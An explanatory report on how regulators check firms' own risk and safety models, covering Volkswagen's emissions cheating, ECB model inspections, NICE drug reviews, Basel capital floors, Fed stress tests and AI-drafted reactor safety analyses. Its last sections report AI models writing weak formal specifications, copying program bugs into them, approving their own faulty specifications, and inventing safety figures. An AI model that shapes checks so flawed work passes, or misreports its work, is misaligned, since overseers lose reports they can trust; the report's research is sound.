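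Regulators measured Volkswagen diesels accurately in the laboratory, but the cars emitted far more on the road. The first sign of a problem came from the ICCT, a research group that tracks official and real fuel use. It hoped to show Europeans that carmakers could build clean diesels, and paid researchers at West Virginia University to test three diesel models sold in the United States with portable equipment. In their 2014 report, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit on the road and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that it was achievable. Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them in its laboratory.

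For more than a year, Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults and unusual driving conditions explained the results. It recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update, which made little difference. Meanwhile, a manager wrote in an internal e-mail that the company first had to decide whether to be honest. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after California and the Environmental Protection Agency threatened not to certify its next models. Employees had deleted thousands of files by then, so even an inquiry with full legal powers may have missed some of what happened.

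Volkswagen blamed a small group of engineers and denied that its top managers had approved the software. It pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and making false statements, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. American courts sent two employees to prison. A German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud in May 2025 and gave two of them prison sentences. The trial of Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, opened in 2024 but stopped because of his health. He has denied wrongdoing.

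In Europe, Volkswagen argued that similar software was legal. The EU's highest court rejected its central argument in 2020. In 2022, the court also ruled on the update that Volkswagen had installed, with the German regulator's approval, to fix the problem. The updated software cleaned the exhaust fully only between 15 and 33°C. EU law allows a carmaker to reduce cleaning if this is needed to protect the engine from sudden damage, but the court held that this couldn't justify software that reduced cleaning for most of the year, so the approved update usually broke the law.

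The scandal also led the German authorities to test 53 diesel models from many makers. In 22 cases, they doubted whether protecting the engine justified the reduced exhaust cleaning, but they didn't find Volkswagen's test-recognition software in any of those 22. Cheating as blatant as Volkswagen's was apparently much rarer than generous use of the engine-protection exception.

### What a reviewer could have found

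| Case | What the firm relied on | What else it knew | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO | 6.1 m, from the standard method | Its own estimate of 15.7 m | Permissible assumption |
| JPMorgan | VaR of $66 million | The old model gave twice as much | Honest error, probably combined with gaming |
| Boeing | Four-second response and a 0.6-degree limit | A ten-second response and a 2.5-degree limit | Permissible assumption and an outdated figure, followed by deception about training |
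| Volkswagen | Clean laboratory results | The car ran differently on the road | Falsification |

Harm doesn't follow this scale. The two firms that relied on accepted assumptions had the worst disasters, while the clearest falsification caused pollution that nobody noticed for years. Punishment followed the scale more closely. Courts convicted Volkswagen employees, but nobody from the other three firms went to prison over these choices.

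JPMorgan's error would probably have been the easiest for an outside reviewer to find. Recalculating one percentage by hand would have exposed the wrong formula. Even without seeing the spreadsheet, the supervisor knew the VaR was about to fall by 44% and could have asked which positions accounted for the difference. Boeing's outdated limit would have been almost as easy to find by comparing the safety assessment with the software Boeing was test-flying.

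The assumption about pilots would have been harder to challenge, because a reviewer who checked it against FAA guidance would have approved it. Testing it required putting ordinary crews in a simulator with a failed sensor and all the alarms it sets off. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of the software had omitted those alarms.

TEPCO's filing would have passed a similar check against the standard method. The regulator needed to ask how high the tsunami would be if the government panel was right, and to insist on an answer. It knew about the panel's assessment, since it had asked that question in 2002. Its weakness in dealing with the company was a bigger obstacle than any lack of information.

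Volkswagen had left the software out of its application, so reading the application would not have revealed it. Reading the code might have, but a modern engine controller contains a huge amount of code, and Volkswagen's engineers had reason to disguise what the software did. Measuring the exhaust on an ordinary road exposed the problem and required no access to the company. This is the only one of the four cases that outsiders uncovered before a large loss or an accident. Journalists reported on JPMorgan's huge positions in early April 2012, when the portfolio was already losing money.

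Inquiries can also discourage firms from creating the records that investigators rely on. TEPCO's calculation became the main evidence against its executives, and a company that had never made the calculation would have been easier to defend. The JPMorgan employee who told a colleague to keep a subject out of e-mails was reasoning in a similar way. Leitner and Yilmaz predicted that a bank might avoid building a detailed model if a regulator could use it against them. A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring every firm to calculate the unfavourable case and file the result, so that firms gain nothing by avoiding the calculation.

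## What regulators found when they inspected the models, and what they changed

Supervisors can inspect far more firms than an official inquiry can. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. Between 2016 and 2021, it and national supervisors checked models at almost every large bank that used them.

### What the European inspectors found

The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) explains that the ECB began the project because banks' risk-weighted assets (each loan or other asset multiplied by its risk weight) seemed to differ by more than the banks' risks did, and because supervisors found the models too complicated to judge easily.

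Inspection teams made 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. They covered nearly all the models for trading and for counterparty risk, the risk that the other party to a derivatives contract fails to pay. The banks had too many credit models to inspect them all, so the teams chose the most important ones and concentrated on the parts that seemed to cause the largest unexplained differences. All the teams used the same method, and those examining credit models also checked the quality of the banks' data. The teams graded each fault by its impact on the bank, from F1 (low) to F4 (very high).

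Every time the inspectors examined a loss given default (LGD) model for households and small businesses, they found some fault in the calculation of past losses. Such a fault can affect the capital a bank must hold. Suppose a borrower defaults on €1 million, and three years later the bank recovers €700,000 and pays its lawyers €50,000. If the bank counts only the money it recovered, its loss is 30%. If it also deducts the legal costs and discounts the result by 5% a year for the delay, its loss is 44%. Required capital is proportional to LGD, so the simpler calculation would lower it by almost a third.

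| Models | Commonest faults | Investigations with at least one severe fault (F3 or F4) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default (PD), households and small businesses | Weak at separating safe borrowers from risky ones; too little data to show that estimates match long-run default rates | 67% |
| LGD, households and small businesses | Calculation of past losses; weak at separating small losses from large ones | 95% |
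| PD and LGD, larger companies, banks and specialised lending | Long-run averages based on very few defaults or on unrepresentative data | 96% |
| Trading risk | Method for calculating value-at-risk; backtesting | About 60%, counting only faults in the value-at-risk method |
| Counterparty risk | The bank's own validation and governance | 60%, counting only those two topics |

The teams recorded more than 5,800 faults and graded about 30% of them as severe. The ECB acknowledges that some faults arose because the rules were unclear or national supervisors had interpreted them differently, so a bank could follow its national supervisor's interpretation for years and still receive a bad grade.

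The ECB followed up with 253 formal decisions. About three-quarters of them contained a limitation, which restricts how a bank may use a model or changes its results. For example, the ECB might require a bank to add 10% to every LGD until it has corrected the calculation. Banks can take more than 18 months to fix a model, so where the ECB found that a fault had made capital requirements too low, it used limitations to raise them immediately.

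The ECB also noticed that it often told banks only to document, analyse or justify their choices better where the rules let them design their own approach. It was more likely to order a change to the calculation where the rules were more precise, as with default rates. This is a serious weakness for a regulator worried about gaming, because inspectors may be able to demand only a better explanation in the areas where banks have the most room to game the rules.

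### What the direction of the corrections shows

Together, the limitations and the model changes that the ECB approved during the review raised risk-weighted assets by 12%, or about €275 billion, for the models examined. At a minimum ratio of 8%, that requires another €22 billion of capital. The average bank's ratio of best-quality capital to risk-weighted assets fell by 0.71 percentage points. In its press release, the ECB (2021) attributed this fall to finding that banks had more risk than they had estimated.

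An increase of this size doesn't necessarily mean that banks had been biased. Suppose 100 banks each need €1 billion of capital. Through honest mistakes, 50 calculate €0.8 billion and the other 50 calculate €1.2 billion, so the total is correct at €100 billion. If inspectors raise the low figures to €1 billion and leave the high ones alone, the total rises by 10% to €110 billion.

The ECB's inspectors were slightly less one-sided than this, since 30% of the decisions approved a material change to a model, and some of those changes may have reduced requirements. But their main task was to make sure that banks had enough capital, and they also added caution where they couldn't tell what the right number was. Some banks had so few defaults among large companies that they based their estimates of loss given default on unrepresentative data. The ECB imposed minimum values for several of these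 models because the data were limited, which doesn't show that the banks' original estimates were too low.

The review is therefore good evidence that many models broke the rules and that banks needed more capital once supervisors enforced the rules, but it is weak evidence of gaming. Larger corrections at banks that had been short of capital would be much stronger evidence of gaming, as in the study of German loans.

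### Independent estimates for medicines

Health systems have a similar problem when they decide which medicines to pay for. In Australia and England, the company that makes a drug submits a cost-effectiveness model, which estimates how much the drug adds to costs and how much health it produces, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health. If the drug costs too much per QALY, the company may have to cut its price or lose the sale.

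*Problems With the Interpretation of Pharmacoeconomic Analyses* (Hill, Mitchell and Henry, 2000) reviewed 326 submissions made to Australia's drug-subsidy scheme between 1994 and 1997, and found significant problems in 218 of them (67%). Of the 249 problems, 154 concerned uncertainty about how well the drug worked compared with the alternatives, and 71 concerned the modelling. Hill and her co-authors considered 159 of the problems avoidable. They doubted that many other organisations, including medical journals, had the resources to check submissions this way. Like the ECB's list of faults, the count shows how much checking such submissions need, but not the companies' motives.

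England offers a better comparison because two teams have often modelled the same drug. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to fund, used to commission a university group to estimate cost-effectiveness alongside the company. *Comparing estimates of cost effectiveness submitted to the National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) by different organisations* (Miners and others, 2005) found that the companies' estimates of the cost per quality-adjusted life year were significantly lower on average than the university groups' estimates for the same drugs.

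A university group that makes a full estimate can arrive at a higher or lower figure than the company's, so one-sided inspection explains this result less well than it explains the ECB's. The result still doesn't show which estimate was right, because academics who advise a health service might lean towards caution, as bank supervisors might.

Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, studied 8,192 published analyses, about 30% of which had industry sponsors. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, they found that sponsored ones had about twice the odds of reporting a cost below $50,000 per QALY. Among studies in which the treatment improved health at an extra cost, sponsored ones reported a cost per QALY about a third lower. These differences probably overstate the effect of modelling alone, because companies may sponsor studies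 mainly of their best products or leave disappointing results unpublished.

### How England's review groups rework a model

In the mid-2000s NICE introduced a faster process in which the company usually writes the only full model. A university group, which the company neither chooses nor pays, receives a working copy. The group asks the company questions, checks the calculations, corrects errors and replaces assumptions it finds unconvincing. It reports the effect of each change separately, then combines its preferred changes into its own estimate.

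Suppose that in a company's model, a cancer drug adds £45,000 in costs and 1.8 QALYs, or £25,000 per QALY. The trial lasted two years, but the company assumed the benefit would continue for the rest of each patient's life. The group finds the model leaves out £3,600 of hospital visits. It also thinks the benefit will fade after five years and that the company overestimated patients' quality of life.

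| Change to the company's model | Extra cost | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £45,000 | 1.80 | £25,000 |
| Add the missing hospital visits | £48,600 | 1.80 | £27,000 |
| Let the benefit fade after five years | £45,000 | 1.20 | £37,500 |
| Reduce the gain in quality of life by 10% | £45,000 | 1.62 | £27,800 |
| All three changes | £48,600 | 1.08 | £45,000 |

For most of NICE's history, its usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, so the drug would pass with any of these changes except the one about fading benefits. A committee can therefore see from the table which disagreement matters. The missing visits are an error that is easy to settle, but nobody can yet know how long the benefit will last. The company can respond to the group's report, and an independent committee then decides which assumptions to accept. The company may also offer a discount that makes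 the drug acceptable under the group's assumptions.

If a bank supervisor adopted this arrangement, banks would find it harder to lower their estimates through several small choices, because the reviewer would publish the effect of each disputed assumption and the combined effect of all of them. The arrangement also gives the firm less influence over its reviewer than nuclear operators have when they arrange their own peer reviews.

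But the group has only a few weeks, and it usually works within the structure that the company designed. If the model leaves out a side effect that appears years later, changing the existing inputs won't reveal it. A company may also submit a more optimistic estimate because it expects the group to make it less favourable. This would put a company that submitted an honest estimate at a disadvantage.

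### Minimum inputs and the output floor

A regulator that can't distinguish gaming from honest error can still limit how much either one lowers a bank's capital requirement. The Basel Committee did this in its 2017 reforms by setting minimum values for the inputs to banks' models. A bank can't use a probability of default below 0.05% for a company, and a bank that estimates its own loss given default (LGD) can't use a figure below 25% for an unsecured corporate loan. The reforms also stopped banks from using their own LGD estimates for other banks and the largest companies, where they have few defaults to learn from.

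Supervisors can easily check whether a bank's inputs meet the required minimums, but the minimums prevent only extreme understatement of risk. A bank could still report a probability of default of 0.06% for a company whose true probability is 0.50%.

Under the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the regulator's standard approach would give. The European Union has been phasing the floor in since 2025, starting at 50%, and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030.

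Suppose a bank's only assets are €10 billion of loans to companies with no external credit rating, on the same terms as the manufacturer's loan at the start. The standard approach gives these loans a risk weight of 100%, so the floor on the bank's risk-weighted assets is €7.25 billion and it needs at least €580 million of capital.

| PD the bank reports | Risk-weighted assets from its model | Capital without the floor | Capital with the floor |
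|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | €8.21bn | €656m | €656m |
| 0.75% | €7.36bn | €589m | €589m |
| 0.50% | €6.19bn | €495m | €580m |
| 0.25% | €4.40bn | €352m | €580m |

If the true PD is 1.00%, a bank that reports 0.25% frees €305 million of capital without the floor, but only €76 million with it. The floor cuts the gain from understatement by three-quarters, and the supervisor doesn't have to prove anything about the bank's motives to apply it. A much lower chance of detection would therefore be enough to deter understatement.

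If an honest bank's borrowers are very safe, with a true PD of 0.25%, the floor makes it hold €228 million more capital than the model-based rules would require. The bank could replace them with borrowers whose PD is about 0.72%, collect more interest and still need no additional capital. Below that level, the floor requires the same capital regardless of PD, which is the flat-tax problem of the original Basel accord.

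The floor also applies to the whole bank, which makes it easier to avoid. Suppose the bank has another €10 billion of loans with a standard weight of 100% and a modelled weight of 95%. The floor for the two sets of loans together is €14.5 billion. The bank can report a PD of 0.50% for the first set and keep the full saving, because its total of €15.7 billion is above the floor. A floor for each portfolio would prevent this but would penalise more banks whose borrowers really are safe.

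### The American proposal to drop credit models

The United States is considering a more drastic change. Its largest banks currently calculate their capital requirement twice, once by the standard approach and once with their own models, and must meet the higher of the two, according to Holland & Knight. A bank whose standard requirement is higher therefore gains nothing by lowering its model-based estimate. In effect, these banks already have an output floor of 100% of the American standard approach.

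On 19 March 2026, the Federal Reserve and the two other federal banking agencies proposed to replace both calculations with one. The proposal would end the use of internal models for credit risk and operational risk (losses from events such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures), according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. Banks could still use models for trading. According to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), they would need supervisors' approval and have to show that the models were robust for each trading desk.

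This division matches the evidence on backtesting, since a bank may wait decades to learn whether it correctly estimated the chance of an enormous lawsuit. The ECB left operational-risk models out of its review because the Basel Committee already opposed their use.

The agencies have publicly defended the new rules mostly as simpler and more consistent, rather than by accusing banks of gaming their models. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), staff argued that parts of the existing rules had added complexity and burden without enough benefit, and that one calculation would be simpler and measure risk more consistently. Requirements for operational risk would depend on a bank's income and expenses. According to a copy of Simpson Thacher's memo on Mondaq, the new methods for operational and trading risk aim to avoid the uncertainty and volatility of the current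 models.

Banks would keep some influence over their capital requirements for credit risk. The risk weight of a mortgage would depend partly on the loan's size relative to the property's value, and that of a corporate loan partly on the bank's own assessment of the company. In the Basel Committee's version for countries that don't use external ratings, a company that the bank judges to be investment-grade can have a risk weight of 65% instead of 100%. A bank would then gain a great deal by moving a borderline company into the investment-grade category, though it could no longer gain by lowering its estimate of a company's probability of default from 0.50% to 0.45%. Supervisors could at least concentrate on borrowers near the investment-grade boundary.

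Other banks could choose whether to adopt the new method, according to the companion notice in the Federal Register. The agencies estimate that up to a third of smaller banks would have significantly lower capital requirements if they adopted it. Each bank will presumably choose whichever method requires less capital, much as Californian forest owners joined the offset programme where the baseline favoured them.

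### Objections to the proposal and the wait for a final rule

Some objections concern how well any standard formula can measure risk. Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies, said he had "some skepticism that regulators can accurately measure operational risk" with a complex formula and asked for comments on a simpler one, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Federal banking agencies issue long-awaited Basel III endgame reproposal* describes the new method for credit risk as more differentiated than the current standard rules but less tailored than internal models. A bank that is unusually good at choosing safe borrowers would therefore benefit less from that skill than it would under internal models.

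Others object to the amount of capital the proposals would require. Federal Reserve staff estimated that the March proposals would reduce the largest banks' requirements by 2.4%, or by 4.8% when combined with planned changes to stress tests. The staff argued that banks would remain well capitalised and that any increase in the chance of failure would be immaterial. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the agencies it supported evidence-based refinement but strongly opposed significant parts of the plan. Removing models doesn't necessarily make a rule stricter, because the regulator also chooses the weights that replace them.

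The agencies also departed from the international standard by deciding against an output floor for trading risk. That leaves the remaining models without one of the simplest protections against understating risk. Supervisors would have to rely more heavily on backtests, which often fail to show that a forecast is too low when markets are calm.

The Federal Reserve's governors voted 6–1 to publish the proposals, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026). Michael Barr, who voted against, had led the agencies' 2023 proposal, which would also have removed banks' credit models, so he presumably objected to something other than their removal. Better Markets later sued the Federal Reserve and Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, alleging that she had secretly met the heads of Wall Street banks to shape the rules. In November, Perera (2026) reported in *Fed Says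 Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* that the defendants had asked the judge to dismiss the case because the rules were still pending.

Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Federal Reserve to approve the final rules that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026). The agencies had not published a final rule by then. The Federal Reserve had given no specific completion date (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026).

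### Stress tests written by the regulator

If the agencies adopt the proposal, the Federal Reserve's own stress-test models will be the most detailed loan-loss models that affect a large American bank's capital requirement. Each year the Federal Reserve describes an imaginary severe recession, with falling house prices and high unemployment. It then uses its models and data about each bank's loans and securities to estimate how much capital the bank would lose.

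The test result sets a bank's stress capital buffer, a requirement on top of the usual minimum. If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 8.5% in the test, and it plans to pay dividends equal to 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 4.0%.

Although a bank can't choose the assumptions in these models, it can still choose which loans to make. For many years the Federal Reserve didn't publish the models in full. In a 2019 policy statement, it warned that full disclosure could help banks change their businesses to improve their results without reducing their risk. It also feared that banks would copy its models and that the whole industry might then overlook the same danger.

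Suppose the Federal Reserve's model assumes that every loan on commercial property loses 4% in the recession, when loans on offices would actually lose 7% and loans on warehouses 1%. For a bank with $5 billion of each, the model correctly projects a loss of $400 million. If the bank learns that the model treats both types alike, it can sell the warehouse loans and buy office loans, which pay more interest. The model would still project a loss of $400 million, but the bank would actually lose $700 million.

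The banks answered that a model that sets a binding requirement is part of the law, so the public should be able to see it and comment on it. Banking groups sued the Federal Reserve over this in December 2024. They also complained that results moved unpredictably from year to year, making it hard to plan. With disclosure, an outsider who sees the property model in the example could also point out that offices and warehouses behave differently.

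On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve's governors voted 6–1 to finalise its stress test reforms (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will ask for public comments on its models and scenarios every year, and average each bank's results over two years. A bank with results of 4.0% one year and 2.8% the next would have an average of 3.4%. Averaging makes requirements steadier, but when a bank becomes riskier, only half of the increase in its requirement will take effect in the first year.

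Keeping the models secret may not have done much to stop banks from tailoring their portfolios to them. Glasserman and Tangirala (2016), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that banks' projected losses were very highly correlated from year to year. A bank that has seen several years of results can work out roughly how the models treat different loans. Publishing the models would make this easier and more precise, especially for small features that a bank couldn't infer from its total projected losses.

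In economic theory, neither full secrecy nor full disclosure is always best. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) show that banks game the model if the regulator reveals it, but hiding it can make them avoid worthwhile investments for fear of failing the test. The regulator can reduce that fear by making the secret test easier to pass, but some disclosure may still be better, for instance when a capital shortfall would not be very costly.

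The yearly comments could introduce a bias of their own. Banks have much more reason to point out where a model overstates losses than where it understates them. If the Federal Reserve corrects mainly the errors it hears about, the test will become easier over time even if each correction is right. The ECB's inspectors could have produced the opposite bias by concentrating on estimates that were too low.

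The reforms will also let researchers test whether banks tailor their portfolios by moving towards loans whose losses the published models underestimate. Researchers can do this with the detailed data the Federal Reserve collects on large banks' loans, and could then compare banks that have little capital to spare with those that have plenty.

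## Tests of AI systems that write models, specifications and safety analyses

AI systems have begun to write some of the documents that regulators and engineers use to judge products, including chapters of reactor safety analyses and formal specifications for checking software. So far, researchers have tested this work much more thoroughly for software than for reactors.

### A chapter of a reactor licence application in a day

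In March 2026 the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool called Gordian had converted the preliminary safety analysis of a gas-cooled reactor into sections of an application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Gordian, made by the company Everstar, produced 208 pages in one day. The Department said a team usually needs four to six weeks for this work.

The result was only chapter 5 of a licence application, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), although FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* called it an application. Experts had already written the safety documents that Gordian worked from, and they also wrote instructions for each step, including a rule that it should state only what it could cite. The demonstration therefore tested whether an AI tool could find, rearrange and reference an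 existing analysis, not whether it could work out which accidents might happen.

The one day covers generating the document but excludes checking it, and the four to six weeks is a typical figure rather than the measured time of a team doing the same job. An expert later reviewed the output and found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft, whereas Everstar (2026) reported praise from "expert reviewers" in the plural. None of these accounts gives the number of errors the review found, and the Department was still developing a scale for grading the tool.

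A Department spokesperson told Nuclear News that Gordian needed to get better at distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. If a reactor's coolant normally runs at 700 to 750°C and must never exceed 850°C, a document that gives 850°C as the top of the normal range would let operators run the reactor with no margin. Gordian also flagged missing and inconsistent information in its sources. This is useful, but a missing number is easier to notice than an accident that nobody has thought of.

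Companies are already adopting these systems before better evidence is available. In November, NuScale Power (2026), which has an NRC-approved design for a small reactor, said it was extending Gordian to its licensing and quality assurance work after a successful pilot. The company mentioned efficiency gains but gave no error rates.

### Errors in the Idaho case study

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a different tool at Idaho National Laboratory and describes the tool's mistakes in detail. Microsoft's tool used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It searched a set of engineering documents for relevant passages and used them to write the opening chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical reactor at a real test facility.

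For one section, on the plant's major structures, the researchers gave the same prompt to two newer chatbots. They scored all three results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Measure | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical meaning and units | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| References to sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |

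The design documents limited leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second in a pressure test. The Microsoft tool wrote 10,500, which no source document supported. A building that leaked 8,000 would fail under the real limit but pass under the draft's. ChatGPT gave the right limit but left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. It still scored 5 for factual correctness, so that score alone would not have revealed the serious omission.

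Nuclear safety analysts then read the whole chapter that the Microsoft tool had written. The chapter gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, although the facility can take only 20. It also described boric acid controls and an emergency core cooling system, which belong to other kinds of reactor. The tool seems to have filled gaps with details typical of the industry, which is especially risky for a new design. An analyst will quickly notice a power figure 30 times too high, but may miss a wrong leak limit because it looks plausible.

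The tool's settings also affected what it wrote. When the researchers let it use passages that were only loosely relevant, it added plausible features, such as secondary control centres, that the sources didn't clearly support. With the strictest setting, it left out details such as wind and snow loads. The operator of such a tool can therefore affect what a draft includes by choosing among permissible settings before anyone reads it.

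The analysts estimated that the draft would halve the time needed to write the document, but nobody timed them. An old model made most of the errors, and the newer models did better. But one section is too small a sample to show how often even the best model would make a dangerous mistake.

### Writing an analysis to understand the risk

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, object that licensing documents are a means to an end. The people responsible for a plant have to understand its risks, and they learn much of this by doing the analysis. An engineer who traces every way the cooling could fail might discover that two pumps share a power supply and change the design, but may never check for this when editing a finished draft.

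Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that expert review will catch the errors. People tend to trust a computer's output over other information, which psychologists call automation bias, and fluent text with subtle mistakes is hard to check. Guerra and Khlaaf expect that a careful enough review could take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite a 2025 review in which NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman found no study of how automating safety arguments affects the people supervising the work.

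The Department of Energy says that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Nicholas Buggs, a technology official at the NRC, told a symposium that experts are "always looking at the outputs", though he was speaking about AI generally and not about applicants' documents. These statements address the concern that nobody will check AI's work, but they don't show that the reviewers catch its errors. Researchers could test that by planting the same ten errors in an AI-written draft and a human-written one and counting how many each group of reviewers found.

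Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence on accuracy is weaker. They cite a test in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions correctly, which is a poor guide to how newer models perform when given the design documents. But their argument about understanding would apply even to a perfect draft. That argument is a weak objection to the Gordian demonstration, where experts had already done the analysis, but it will be stronger if the Department carries out its longer-term plan to have AI tools draft the preliminary safety analyses too.

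### Specifications that demand too little

Tests on software are cleaner because a machine can check the result. A formal specification defines a program's valid inputs and the correct outputs for them, and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets the specification for every valid input. If the specification requires too little, the verifier can correctly prove that a useless program meets it.

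Suppose someone wants a program that sorts numbers, turning 3, 1, 1 into 1, 1, 3. The first specification in the table requires only that the output be in order, and each later one adds one more requirement.

| What the specification demands | A wrong output that it accepts |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It is also as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains the same values as the input | 1, 3, 3 |
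| Each value also occurs as often as in the input | None |

Under the first specification, the verifier would certify a program that always returned an empty list. An AI model has written almost exactly this program, according to *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a study of AI-written programs with proofs. The specification was meant to make the program sort a list and remove duplicates. It said that a number is in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. Both halves of that statement are false for any number the program leaves out, so an empty list satisfies it. The model's program returned an empty list, and the proof checker accepted it.

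*DafnyCert* (2026) defines a specification as weak if two programs can both pass it and still give different outputs for the same valid input. Finding two such programs proves that the specification is weak, but weakness isn't always a mistake. A specification for a route planner may reasonably allow any of several equally short routes. A strong specification can also be wrong, for example if it requires a list to be sorted in descending order when the user wanted ascending.

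A specification can also be empty because its assumptions contradict each other. If it assumes that a list has more than five items and fewer than three, no list qualifies, and the verifier can prove anything about the program. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a subtler case from mathematics. A translation of the formal statement back into ordinary language had seemed faithful, but reviewers of the proof later found that two of its assumptions contradicted each other. The project now replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary one and checks whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions are probably contradictory.

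Sometimes a specification is too weak and too strict at once. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of an AI-written specification for a program that switches letters between upper and lower case and leaves other characters alone. The verifier reported no errors, but the specification required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so a program that turned every lower-case letter into Q would pass. The specification also excluded valid inputs such as the plus sign.

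### How often the proof passes on a wrong program

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* using 903 incorrect programs that people had written for programming contests. They gave three AI models each program and a description of what it should do, without saying that the program was wrong. If a specification is faithful to the description, an attempt to prove that the incorrect program meets it should fail.

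| Model | Specifications the verifier could read | Proof passed anyway | Specification had copied the bug | Specification was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 33 (4.5%) | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 69 (13.5%) | 36 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 83 (16.9%) | 48 | 35 |

Copying the program's behaviour into the specification was the more common fault for all three models. Suppose a shop wants to give a discount on orders of €100 or more, but its program gives one only on orders above €100. If the AI model reads the program and writes "above €100" into the specification, the program will pass verification despite the error.

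The verifier also failed to prove most of the correct programs, which makes these low rates less reassuring. With GPT-5.5's specifications, it passed 126 of 500 correct programs (25%) and 33 of 903 wrong ones (3.7%). If half of the programs that a company submits are wrong, about one in eight of those that pass will be wrong. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, the share would be nearly two in five.

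Wrong programs passed most often when they were simple. Among wrong programs without branches or loops, the proof passed for 13% of GPT-5.5's readable specifications and 43% of GPT-5.4-mini's. Hardly any programs with nested loops passed, whether wrong or correct. The overall rates were therefore low partly because the verifier could prove so little, and better proof tools could let more wrong programs through.

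The experiment also shows how rewarding successful proofs could make specifications worse. One contest problem asked for the number of cells in a growing diamond, which it defined step by step. When GPT-5.5 was given the description and a correct program, its specification followed that definition, and the verifier couldn't prove that the program's formula matched it. When it was given only the program, it copied the formula into the specification and the proof passed. Copying did no harm here because the program was correct. But a developer who always kept the version that passed would favour copying, which accounted for most of the bugs that got through.

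Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, so their results may understate what these models can do. They also used automatic tests to sort the failures into "copied" and "too weak", and those tests agreed only moderately with human reviewers. That sorting doesn't affect the number of wrong programs that passed.

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models more help. The models wrote specifications for 581 contest problems. They could use a verifier and revise their work, but they had no program to copy. The researchers turned each specification into a program and ran it on hidden examples, many of which were inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's solutions. Comparing each specification with an expert's would have taken a lot of work, and *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points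 out that even the best models seldom manage to prove two specifications equivalent.

| Model | Accepted every valid example | Also rejected every invalid one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 78% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 51% |

About a fifth of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted every valid example but also at least one invalid one, so a test with only valid examples would have made it seem nearly as good as Gemini. The true rates may be somewhat lower than those in the table's last column, because a specification can pass all the examples and still be wrong.

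Asking an AI model to review the specifications helped only partly. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49. It also wrote correct programs for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification. A developer therefore can't assume that an AI system that is good at a task will also be good at stating what counts as success.

### World models written as program code

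Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that AI models could write world models as programs. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), a preprint led by employees of the software company Quome, describes a system that produces such programs. A person lists the variables, possible actions and rules in plain language, and an AI model writes a program that calculates the effect of each action. The system accepts the program if it has the right form and runs on trial cases without breaking any invariant, a condition that must always hold. A second AI model can also criticise the program.

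The researchers tested the method on three small artificial worlds with known rules, including a triage queue in which patients can get worse while they wait. The accepted programs predicted all 24 test runs of 20 steps exactly. A language model that predicted each step directly made at least one error in every run. Even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long run, and a correct program avoids this problem.

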